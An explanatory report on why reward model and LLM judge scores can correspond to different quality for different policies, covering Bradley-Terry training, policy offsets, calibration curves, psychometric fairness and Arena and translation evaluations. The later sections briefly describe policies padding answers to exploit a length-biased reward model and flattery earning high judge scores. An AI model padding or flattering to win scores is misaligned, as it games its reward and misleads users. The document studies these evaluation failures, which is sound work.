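# Why the same reward model score can mean different quality for different policies

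## What reward model scores are and how they are used to compare policies

Reward models and LLM judges are programs that take a piece of generated text and return a score or verdict on its quality. Developers use the results to rank language models, filter training data and train new models, and they usually assume that a given score means the same quality whichever model wrote the text. This assumption failed in a 2023 evaluation of Chinese-to-English machine translation, in which XCOMET, an automatic metric, scored the output of 15 systems and human experts rated the same systems by deducting points for errors. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, matched the XCOMET scores to the human ratings. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of -5.2 for one system and -10.2 for another, roughly twice the penalty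 for errors.

### Policies, scorers, quality and style

The term *policy* comes from reinforcement learning. Here it means a language model, together with its prompt and sampling settings, that produces the responses to be scored. The definition includes the prompt and settings because they affect the responses, so one model with two different standing instructions counts as two policies. The translation systems above are also policies.

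A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences or ratings to assign a single number to a prompt and response. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to score a response or choose between two.

A reward model score is meant to measure *quality*, which has no fixed meaning until someone names an outside criterion for it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), for example, checks reward models against human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, the share of key content that a summary recovers, and an automatic test of whether a response obeyed its instructions. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another, so anyone who claims that a reward model overrates a policy has to specify the criterion.

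*Style* means the form of a response rather than its content, including length, lists, bold text, emoji and tone. Whether style contributes to quality also depends on the criterion. If human raters find a numbered list easier to follow, then by their ratings the list makes the response better. The scorer is biased only if it weights the list more heavily than the raters do.

### Learning from preferences

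Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit the model's scores to those choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that long predates language models. It gives each response a latent strength. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B on prompt x is

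P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

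Training adjusts the model to make the average of the following loss, over all the pairs, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss on that pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes B's score up relative to A's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Changing them from 2.0 and 1.0 to 102 and 101 affects neither the probability nor the loss. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), and notes that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities, so more preference data of this kind cannot distinguish them. A single score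 of 2.0 therefore has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Reading it as the probability that the response is correct requires a further step that relates scores to outcomes.

The loss does not fix the level of a prompt's scores, but that level need not be random. On one set of human-rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between a prompt's average score and its average human rating, though some of their reward models were trained on ratings rather than pairs. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict a policy's average reward on a prompt, which they call somewhat surprising. They suggest that this may be because preference datasets tend to have many prompts with few responses each, which may push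 a reward model toward a single scale. Another possible reason is that some responses, such as refusals, may get low rewards in training regardless of the prompt. Both explanations are conjectures, and the loss does not guarantee a single scale.

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. Adding 1 only to the scores of one policy's responses changes the loss if the training pairs compare those responses with another policy's. But the training data doesn't always include such pairs. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses in a pair come from the same fine-tuned model, so annotators never directly compare that model's responses with responses from any other source.

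### Four kinds of scorer

A *scalar reward model* outputs one number per response, with no explanation. Developers typically build one by adding a small layer to a language model to convert its final internal state into a score. They usually fit it with Bradley-Terry training, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) describes other methods, including regression onto absolute ratings and classification of answers as correct or incorrect. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, regression fixes the level of the scores, because a model that adds a constant to all its scores on a prompt misses the ratings by that constant. But it fixes the level only for the responses in the training data, averaged over the policies that wrote them.

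Some LLM judges rate individual responses. The user writes grading instructions, and the judge replies with a digit, which can vary from one query to the next; for two commercial judges, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the mean of ten replies per response. Other judges choose between two responses. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, which allows a verdict for assistant A, assistant B or a tie, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants. Evaluators turn these verdicts into a score called the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge picks a policy's response over that of a fixed *reference policy*. Leaderboards use win rates much as they use average scores.

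Researchers in translation and summarization developed trained automatic metrics, such as XCOMET, separately from reward models. These metrics tend to cover one task, while reward models cover many. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the division is mostly an accident of which research communities developed them, since both take in generated text and output a score for how good it is. To test whether a metric could compete at a reward model's job, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the one people had rated higher in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 77%.

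Scorers that output a scalar, a digit or a verdict also share a gap in their validation. Their builders fit or check them on text from a particular collection of policies. Their outputs are then used in comparisons that include other policies, or that require the scorer to be fair to each policy in the collection, not just right on average.

### What people do with the scores

Best-of-N sampling requires the least of a reward model. A developer draws N responses to a prompt from one policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so the reward model only has to rank one policy's responses to the same prompt correctly. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

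*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of policies by their mean scores under five reward models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. Because every policy answers the same prompts, any constant that a reward model adds to every score on a prompt cancels when one policy's mean is subtracted from another's, but an error tied to a particular policy remains. The rest of this report calls such an error a *policy offset*: the amount by which a scorer's average for a policy is above or below what the policy's quality warrants.

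Reward model scores can also determine which policy answers a given prompt. RoBoN, a method from Liu and colleagues, chooses which of several language models to sample from based on reward scores and how much the answers agree. Hasanaliyev and colleagues choose a model before generating any response, by predicting the reward each model would earn on the prompt. Both methods can choose the wrong model if the reward model scores one policy higher than another for responses of equal quality.

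Filtering applies one threshold or ranking to a whole pool of responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the top response per prompt selects responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the top five overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.3 to all four scores on the fifth prompt would not change the Bradley-Terry loss or the top response for each prompt, but the top five overall would then include two responses to the fifth prompt and none to the first.

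The same score cutoff can keep a much larger share of one response pool than of another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set raw-score thresholds for six reward models to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a set of human-rated responses. For five of the models, the same thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2, a later set with different response sources and raters. The HelpSteer2 responses may be better, or the reward models may be biased in their favor, and which is true can't be determined from the scores alone. Lambert adds that some teams mix responses from several models in one pool before filtering, and that there is no established practice for doing so.

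The last use is as a training reward. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the standard objective, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, the policy maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the price of drifting away from the model that began the run. Constants attached to prompts drop out here as well, since equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy. But the policy changes as training goes on. The reward is a sound guide only if a score means the same for the thousandth version of the policy as it did for the first.

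The table shows how each use responds to two kinds of shift in the scores.

| Use | Constant added to all scores on one prompt | Constant added to all scores of one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N from one policy | No effect | No effect |
| Policy averages on shared prompts | No effect on the gap | Moves the gap by the constant |
| Choosing a policy for one prompt | No effect | Can reverse the choice |
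| One threshold or ranking for a pool | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
| Training reward | No effect on the optimal policy | Can pull training toward that policy's way of writing |

### The assumption under test

Every use in which policies compete rests on an assumption that people seldom state. Take all the responses of policy k that received the score s, and average their quality. Call the result fₖ(s). Over the whole range of scores this gives the policy's *score-to-quality curve*. The same calculation on the responses of all policies together gives a pooled curve, f. Anyone who ranks K policies by their average scores, von Däniken and colleagues observe, implicitly assumes that

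f = f₁ = f₂ = … = f_K.

The requirement that different systems have the same curve is separate from the more familiar one that the pooled curve rise, meaning that higher scores generally go with better text. The usual test of a metric, correlation with human judgments, checks only whether the pooled curve rises. XCOMET's pooled curve does rise, but at a score of 0.7 the curves for the two translation systems are five points apart.

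Policies can differ in quality and still satisfy the assumption, since a better policy may have more of its responses high on the curve they all share. Whether the assumption holds for a given scorer also depends on how quality is defined. Two policies may have the same curve when quality is measured by helpfulness ratings but quite different curves when it is measured by checking correctness.

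## How the same score can correspond to different quality

Two policies can have different score-to-quality curves because the reward model is biased toward one of them. The curves can also differ without such bias if one policy is better and the reward model makes random errors. The gap between the curves is not enough to identify the cause. The cause matters because bias can reverse a ranking by mean score, while random error generally does not.

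### From the curve to the average

Recall that fₖ(s) is the average quality of policy k's responses at score s. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, of which 40 score 4 and 60 score 6. If the 4s have an average quality of 3 and the 6s an average quality of 5, the policy's mean quality is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The same weighting works for any set of scores, so

mean quality of policy k = average of fₖ(s) over policy k's own scores.

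This identity holds however bad the scorer is. But an evaluator who has only scores doesn't know fₖ and has to substitute something for it, usually the pooled curve f_G (G for global). As von Däniken and colleagues point out, this can go wrong even if every curve rises. If two policies receive identical scores but one policy's curve lies a constant C above the other's, that policy is better by C despite the tie. Their most extreme example is Random-sysname, a deliberately useless baseline that gives each translation system a fixed score based on its name and adds random noise. Within one system, a higher score doesn't indicate a better translation, so each system's curve is flat.

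Ranking policies by mean score is also reliable only if the shared curve is roughly straight. Suppose all policies share a curve on which scores of 0, 5 and 10 correspond to qualities of 0, 8 and 10. A policy that always scores 5 has a mean quality of 8. A policy that scores 10 on 60% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a higher mean score (6) but a lower mean quality (6).

### One score, several kinds of response

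A scorer reduces a whole response to one number, so responses of different quality can share a score. Suppose that short, correct answers of quality 7 and long, polished answers of quality 4 both score 6. If nine in ten of policy A's responses with that score are short and correct, their average quality is 6.7. If only one in ten of policy B's are, the average is 4.3. The averages differ because the policies produce different mixes of responses, even though the scorer would give any individual response the same score whichever policy wrote it.

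*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) analyzes the same problem in using a classifier to estimate how common toxic comments are on different platforms. Suppose the scores of toxic comments have the same distribution on every platform, and so do the scores of harmless comments. At any given score, a larger share of comments will then be toxic on a platform where toxic comments are more common. The curve that relates scores to toxicity therefore differs between platforms, even though the classifier works the same way on all of them.

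Wu and Resnick show that the curve can move even when the text alone determines the label, as when readers judge a product review helpful from what it contains. Two texts with the same score can have different chances of being helpful, so if one of them becomes more common, the average at that score changes. The curve is stable under stricter conditions, for example if each score corresponds to exactly one kind of text, but no reward model comes close to meeting that condition.

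### Two causes in one model

A small model separates favoritism from random error. Let the score of a response be

s = q + d + e.

Here q is the response's quality, which is normally distributed around the policy's mean m. The policy offset d is the same for all of the policy's responses. The error e is normally distributed with mean zero and is unrelated to quality. It can be the same each time a response is scored. For example, if a scorer always gives too much weight to a particular phrase, the resulting error counts as random here, as long as such errors average out over the policy's responses.

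The policy's scores center on m + d. A response that scores above that center is probably better than the policy's average response, but it probably also has a positive error. Let L be the share of the variance in the policy's scores that comes from quality, or var(q) / (var(q) + var(e)). On average a fraction L of the response's surplus is quality and the rest is luck, so

f(s) = m + L(s − d − m).

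Take L = 0.5, and let policy A have a mean quality of 5 and policy B a mean quality of 3.

| Policy | Mean quality | Offset | Mean score | Average quality at a score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 0 − 5) = 5.5 |
| B without an offset | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 0 − 3) = 4.5 |
| B with an offset | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 2 − 3) = 3.5 |

Even with no offset, responses from A that score 6 are on average one point higher in quality than responses from B that score 6. A 6 is one point above A's mean score but three points above B's, so more of B's 6 is likely to come from noise in the score. The mean scores, 5 for A and 3 for B, still match the policies' mean quality. Mean scores can therefore rank policies correctly even when their curves of quality against score differ, but using one policy's curve to interpret another's scores is justified only if the curves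 coincide.

If B has an offset of 2, A and B have the same mean score of 5, although A is still two points better on average. At a score of 6, A's quality is now two points higher than B's, rather than one.

When L is the same for both policies, the gap at any score is

f_A(s) − f_B(s) = (1 − L)(m_A − m_B) + L(d_B − d_A).

The first term comes from the real difference in quality and the second from the difference in offsets. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same expression for candidates exactly at the cutoff of a biased selection process, such as a hiring panel or a grant committee, and concludes that a gap alone does not identify a bias. Economists have long used such gaps to test for discrimination, reasoning that if the admitted members of one group outperform those of another, selection was presumably harder on the first group. This inference is sound if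 the groups have the same mean quality. Policies on a leaderboard generally differ in mean quality, and the purpose of ranking them is to find out which is better.

A more accurate scorer affects the two terms differently. If L rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap without an offset falls from 1 to 0.2, while the gap with an offset of 2 stays at 2. Averaging several judges can raise L only by removing errors that the judges do not share. Arbuzov calculates that a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel's random noise falls to 0.29 of one member's, so its scores are steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased.

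### What a pooled curve does to strong and weak policies

An evaluator with some human ratings might fit one curve to the data from all policies and use it to convert each policy's scores into quality. This pulls the policies toward each other even if the scorer has no bias. Suppose A and B contribute equally many responses, neither has an offset, and quality and error each have a variance of 1 within each policy. The policy means lie one point either side of 4, which adds 1 to the variance of both quality and scores in the pooled data. The pooled variance of quality is then 2 and that of scores is 3, and the best straight line through the data is

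quality = 4 + (2/3)(s − 4).

At A's mean score of 5 the line gives 4.67, and at B's mean score of 3 it gives 3.33. A's estimate is a third of a point too low and B's is a third of a point too high, so a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.33. (The exact pooled curve bends slightly, but the errors are nearly the same.) Because random error makes extreme scores unreliable, the line pulls every score toward the pooled mean of 4, but A's scores should be pulled toward 5 and B's toward 3. Wu and Resnick describe the same effect in toxicity estimates, where applying one comment collection's calibration curve to another makes any real change between them look smaller.

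Von Däniken and colleagues use the *Expected Deviation* to measure how a scorer treats a policy. It is the average of f_G over the policy's scores minus the policy's mean quality, so a positive value means that the pooled curve overrates the policy. Here the values are −0.33 for A and +0.33 for B, although both offsets are zero. XCOMET's deviations on the translation data follow the same pattern, with the best systems underrated and the weakest overrated. Some of this pattern would remain even if XCOMET treated all systems alike.

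The size of the effect depends on the scorer's accuracy. If L were 0.9, the two deviations would shrink to about 0.05. An offset is more serious. If B has its offset of 2 again, the two policies have identical score distributions, so the pooled curve assigns both a quality of 4, and the deviations become −1 and +1. No conversion that uses only the score can distinguish them.

### The same dispute in educational testing

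Psychologists have argued over a version of this problem since the 1960s, with groups of students instead of policies and later grades instead of quality. Anne Cleary, who compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools, proposed the first quantitative definition of test bias. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) recounts that Cleary considered a test biased for a subgroup if the line fitted to everyone consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for that subgroup. The scorer without an offset is biased by this standard, because the pooled line overrates B and underrates A.

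Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, prefer a different standard, which requires that people of equal ability have the same distribution of test scores whichever group they belong to. In the model, this means that every policy has the same offset and the same spread of errors, so the scorer without an offset passes. The psychometrician Roger Millsap had shown that when groups differ in ability, a test that meets one of the standards almost always violates the other.

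The scorer may therefore have to be biased for the curves to coincide. Suppose it takes two points off every response by B, so that d = −2. B's average quality at a score of 6 becomes 3 + 0.5 × (6 + 2 − 3) = 5.5, the same as A's, and the two curves agree at every score. But a response by B scores two points less than an equally good response by A, and the gap between the mean scores is 4 instead of 2. So whether the curves match doesn't prove whether the scorer is fair to both policies. This report therefore defines the offset at equal quality, not at equal score.

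Comparing the policies' scores at equal quality is difficult because human ratings also contain errors. Suppose again that there is no offset, and that rater noise accounts for half the variance in the ratings of each policy's responses. Among responses rated 4, A's have a mean score of 5 + 0.5 × (4 − 5) = 4.5 and B's have a mean score of 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 3.5. An evaluator who groups responses by rating will conclude that the scorer favors A, while one who groups the same responses by score will find that raters prefer A's and conclude that the scorer is unfair to A. Borsboom and colleagues warn of the same reversal in studies of student groups. Some of those studies had taken a gap at equal scores as evidence that tests favor lower-scoring minorities.

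That much rater noise is realistic. For HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use one method to estimate that a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.48, where 1 would mean no noise, and that the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.73. The reversal disappears in averages over many responses because rater noise and scorer error both cancel out. In the model, a policy's mean score minus its mean rating is d. Real scores and ratings are in different units, so subtracting them requires first converting one into the other.

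The curves still matter to anyone who filters responses with a threshold, because the quality of the responses that pass depends on them. With the variances above, no offsets and a threshold of 6, about 24% of A's responses pass, with an average quality of 5.9, while fewer than 2% of B's pass, with an average quality of 4.8. Borsboom and colleagues prove a related result for tests that measure two groups equally well. If the groups differ only in mean ability, a person who passes is more likely to be suitable if they come from the group with the higher mean. Heesen and Romeijn later corrected and generalized the results in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (2022).

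### Where a policy offset comes from

A reward model learns to reward whatever accompanied quality in its training data. Suppose that in this data, each extra 100 words came with half a point of quality that the model can't detect. Adding 0.5 to the score per 100 words then makes the model more accurate on that data. But if policy B is prompted to be thorough and writes responses that are 400 words longer but no better, each response scores two points more than its quality warrants, which is the offset in the example above.

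According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), preference learning rewards attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality, and length is the standard example. The paper cites work that attributes this to the data, where the labels favor the attribute on average and the attribute correlates with real quality. The correlation makes such an attribute hard to remove, because using it does help the reward model score quality to some extent.

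In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measure how much a reward model relies on chosen features, such as length, confidence and flattery. They find the weighted sum of these features that best approximates the model's scores on a collection of responses, and take each feature's weight as the model's reliance on it. Because the fit depends on the responses, the same model can have different reliance on length in two different collections. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the collection. They call a feature spurious if it adds no information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. For example, length could help predict quality among responses from many writers but not among those from a single long-winded policy.

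The offset between score and quality depends on both the scorer and the policy, so a developer can't measure it once on a benchmark and subtract it everywhere. More preference data of the same kind may not help, because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, a spurious feature can fit the comparisons as well as a relevant one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, also find that the link between judge scores and quality differs across policies, which they attribute to response style, so they test whether a calibration holds for each new policy.

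Selection can create an offset even without a preference for any style. Suppose B has no offset at first, but draws 16 responses to each prompt and submits the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. B's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the submitted response scores about 3 + 1.77 × √2 = 5.5. On average, half of that 2.5-point gain is error in the score, so the response's actual quality averages about 4.25.

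If an evaluator now compares the policies by the same scores, B at 5.5 beats A at 5. But A's responses have an average quality of 5, while B's score with best-of-16 sampling overstates its quality by 1.25. This offset is a property of the policy, because a policy includes its sampling settings. Arbuzov gives the general formula for the offset as √(V(1 − L)) × m_N, where V is the variance of the error and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The offset grows slowly with N. A second scorer whose errors were unrelated to the first's would not share it.

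### Which uses survive which errors

Offsets are one of several ways scores can depart from quality. In the table, a different slope means that an extra point of quality raises one policy's scores more than another's. A reversed order means that within one policy, higher-scoring responses are worse than lower-scoring ones. Each entry covers one error in isolation.

| Error in the scores | Best of N from one policy | Policy averages on shared prompts | Choosing a policy for one prompt | One threshold or ranking for a pool | Training reward |
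|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset per prompt | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Offset per policy | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Fails | Can fail |
| Different slope per policy | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Right direction, wrong strength |
| Reversed order within a policy | Fails | Can survive | Can fail | Fails | Fails |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski listed the effects of a prompt offset in a similar table and tested how much the offset matters in practice. They subtracted from each response's score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it replaced half of the responses in the top 30% of a HelpSteer pool. The new responses had a mean helpfulness rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced,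 so the average of the selected set fell by 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 points on the 0 to 4 scale. Each prompt's average score evidently contained information about quality, which the subtraction removed.

The same researchers also trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a target for each prompt's mean score. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the target was slightly more accurate at choosing between responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But the top 30% of responses it selected across prompts had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than the other version's. A benchmark that compares only responses to the same prompt would therefore have ranked the worse model for filtering higher.

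When two policies have different slopes, responses of equal quality get different scores except at the quality level where the policies' scores agree. Suppose both policies score 5 for a response of quality 5, but each further point of quality adds 2 to A's score and only 0.5 to B's. If A's mean quality is 6 and B's is 7, their mean scores are 7 and 6, which is the wrong order. If all policies share the same slope, their order is correct and only the size of the gaps is off. The size of the gaps still matters in training because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies.

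A reversed order is the only error in the table that spoils best-of-N sampling. If a policy pads its answers when it lacks the answer, and the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, the policy's highest-scoring responses will be its worst, and drawing more samples will make the selected response worse. The policy's average score may still rank it correctly against other policies, because the order of responses within a policy doesn't determine the order of the policies' averages. Landesberg and Narayan give flattery as an everyday example of scores and value moving in opposite directions, since effusive agreement can get a high score from an inexpensive judge and be of little use to the user.

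How accurate a score must be also depends on what people use it to report. If the scores on a leaderboard are all offset by 2, the ranking is correct but every published score is wrong. Landesberg and Narayan therefore require a ranking to use scores that keep the policies in order, and a claim about a policy's absolute quality to use scores whose average error for that policy is zero.

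## Reward model and metric scores set against human ratings

An evaluator can look for policy offsets by comparing each policy's average score with its average human rating, since random errors mostly cancel in averages. If one policy has a lower average human rating than another but a higher average score, the two policies probably have different offsets.

### Reward models and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Zhu and colleagues compared the Elo ratings of 24 policies with their mean scores under five reward models on the AlpacaEval prompts. Under every reward model, the policies' mean scores had a strong positive correlation with their Elo ratings.

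*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) found similar agreement on a larger scale. Eight reward models and many LLM judges scored the responses of 63 policies to 500 difficult prompts. The ranking from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which was also one of Zhu and colleagues' five reward models, had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the Arena ranking. This means the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of policies in the same order. The highest correlation among the eight reward models was 0.82.

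However, some scores differ greatly from human ratings. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO is Google's small Gemma 2 chat model further trained with SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its Elo rating of 1216 places it ninth of the 24 policies, but some reward models gave it higher mean scores than much stronger policies. The AlpacaEval leaderboard, which uses an LLM judge and adjusts for length, ranks it first with a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, which has an Elo rating of 1285. Zhu and colleagues cite a 98% rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena, so even a nearly perfect correlation across policies doesn't rule out a serious error about one of them.

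Part of this discrepancy could come from the prompts. The reward models scored responses to AlpacaEval's instructions, while Arena users voted on responses to their own questions. Gemma-SimPO may be better at AlpacaEval's instructions than at the questions people ask in the Arena. Gera and colleagues reduced this problem by using prompts that resemble the Arena's harder ones. They still found policies that most scorers misjudged, such as Athene-70B, which many ranked first, so different prompts are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

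Arena votes are also an imperfect measure of quality. Gera and colleagues point out that human preference combines helpfulness, safety, style and other things. An Elo rating therefore already reflects formatting that voters like, and a reward model that overrates a policy relative to its Elo rating must be rewarding style more than voters do, or rewarding something else.

### The Mismatch Degree

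To put a number on the overrating, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates for a policy O against a reference policy R. The first is the win rate that the Elo ratings predict:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O) / 400)).

With ratings of 1216 for Gemma-SimPO and 1273 for GPT-4o mini, the reference policy, P is 0.42. The second win rate comes from the reward model. On each prompt, the logistic function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability, and the average over prompts is

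P̂ = average of σ(s_O − s_R).

The *Mismatch Degree* is the distance between the two, as a share of the largest distance possible:

Mismatch Degree = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The Mismatch Degree runs from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1. Because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the reward model overrates or underrates the policy. The last column of the table gives P̂, calculated from the Mismatch Degree on the assumption that all five reward models overrate Gemma-SimPO.

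| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Implied win rate of Gemma-SimPO over GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 74% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 51% |

Four of the five reward models make similar errors, so averaging their scores would leave most of the offset. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports the same problem with LLM judges, which tend to disagree with human voters in the same cases.

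The differences between the reward models are harder to interpret, because P̂ depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model scores Gemma-SimPO's response 4 points higher than the other response on 80% of prompts and 4 points lower on the rest. Then P̂ is 0.79 and the Mismatch Degree is 0.64. Dividing every score by 20 doesn't change which response scores higher, but P̂ falls to 0.53 and the Mismatch Degree to 0.19. These two Mismatch Degrees span nearly the whole range in the table. Bradley-Terry training is supposed to set the scale of score differences, but BTRM may still have a low Mismatch Degree because its scores are close together, not because it scores Gemma-SimPO more fairly.

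Gera and colleagues avoid the problem by counting how often each policy gets the higher score. P̂ gives a lower bound on this count for Gemma-SimPO. Each prompt on which Gemma-SimPO loses adds at most 0.5 to the sum used to compute P̂, and each win adds at most 1. For P̂ to reach 0.79, Skywork must score Gemma-SimPO higher on at least 58% of prompts. The Elo ratings predict 42%, so Skywork overrates the policy whatever the scale of its scores.

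Scale matters less when the policy changes but the reward model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues computed Skywork's Mismatch Degree for six policies, each against GPT-4o mini.

| Policy | Mismatch Degree under Skywork |
|---|---|
| Gemma-SimPO | 0.639 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 |

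For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Skywork's win rate is within about two percentage points of the Elo prediction. The most informative comparison is between Gemma-2-9b-it and Gemma-SimPO, which was made from it with extra preference training. The two models are the same size, but Gemma-SimPO's Mismatch Degree is four times as high.

Later Arena votes changed the result little. In a more recent leaderboard, Gemma-SimPO had risen to 1278 and GPT-4o mini to 1316, which raises Gemma-SimPO's predicted win rate against GPT-4o mini from 42% to 45%. Skywork's Mismatch Degree would fall only from 0.64 to 0.62. The bias may mostly affect conversational prompts, since correcting it improved Skywork's benchmark accuracy far more on chat than on mathematics or code.

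### Preference-optimized policies as a class

Zhu and colleagues chose Gemma-SimPO because its scores looked too high. To see whether the problem extended beyond this one policy, they scored all 228 policies with responses in the AlpacaEval collection and charted the 60 with the highest mean score under each reward model. Policies trained with preference optimization, most with around 7 billion parameters, ranked far higher than their size would suggest. They conclude that reward models tend to favor such policies, particularly those trained on preference labels from language models.

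The evidence for preference-optimized policies as a class is weaker than the evidence for Gemma-SimPO. Many of the 228 policies never took part in the Arena, so they have no human ratings. Preference optimization is meant to improve responses, so some of these small policies may deserve to rank above larger ones. Selecting the 60 highest scorers also favors overrated policies, however they were trained. A better test would compare many policies before and after preference optimization, with human ratings of both versions.

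Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on six generative reward models, which give a verdict as text rather than just a number. The models compared responses by Gemma-SimPO and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts, with the two responses in random order. The reported Mismatch Degrees imply that DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of the time.

Skywork-Critic, fine-tuned on preference data, chose Gemma-SimPO 662 times and DeepSeek-V3 338 times. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge, split almost evenly. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, came closest to the Arena results, choosing DeepSeek-V3 762 and 783 times respectively.

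Zhu and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may reduce the bias. Their results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 fit this, although both models err slightly in the other direction and underrate Gemma-SimPO. DeepSeek-R1 is also closely related to DeepSeek-V3, so self-preference might explain some of its choices. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, but it chose DeepSeek-V3 in only 61% of the comparisons it decided. The test covers only one pair of policies, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the judges.

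### Fifteen translation systems

The Arena gives each policy only one rating, which is not enough to draw a score-to-quality curve. In the 2023 translation evaluation, human experts rated individual translations that the metric also scored. For each of the 15 Chinese-to-English systems, von Däniken and colleagues had XCOMET scores for 1,976 segments of text and human ratings for 1,177 of them.

They estimated the curves by *isotonic regression*, which finds the curve with the smallest squared distance from the human ratings among all curves that never fall as the score rises. This allows for bends and flat stretches that a straight line would miss. They repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data and averaged the results. They then used the pooled curve to compute each system's Expected Deviation, which is positive if the curve overrates the system. The table shows some of the systems.

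| System | Mean human rating | Human rank | Mean XCOMET score | XCOMET rank | Expected Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 | 1 | 0.889 | 2 | −0.820 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.305 | 2 | 0.893 | 1 | −0.494 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.785 | 6 | 0.856 | 8 | −0.027 |
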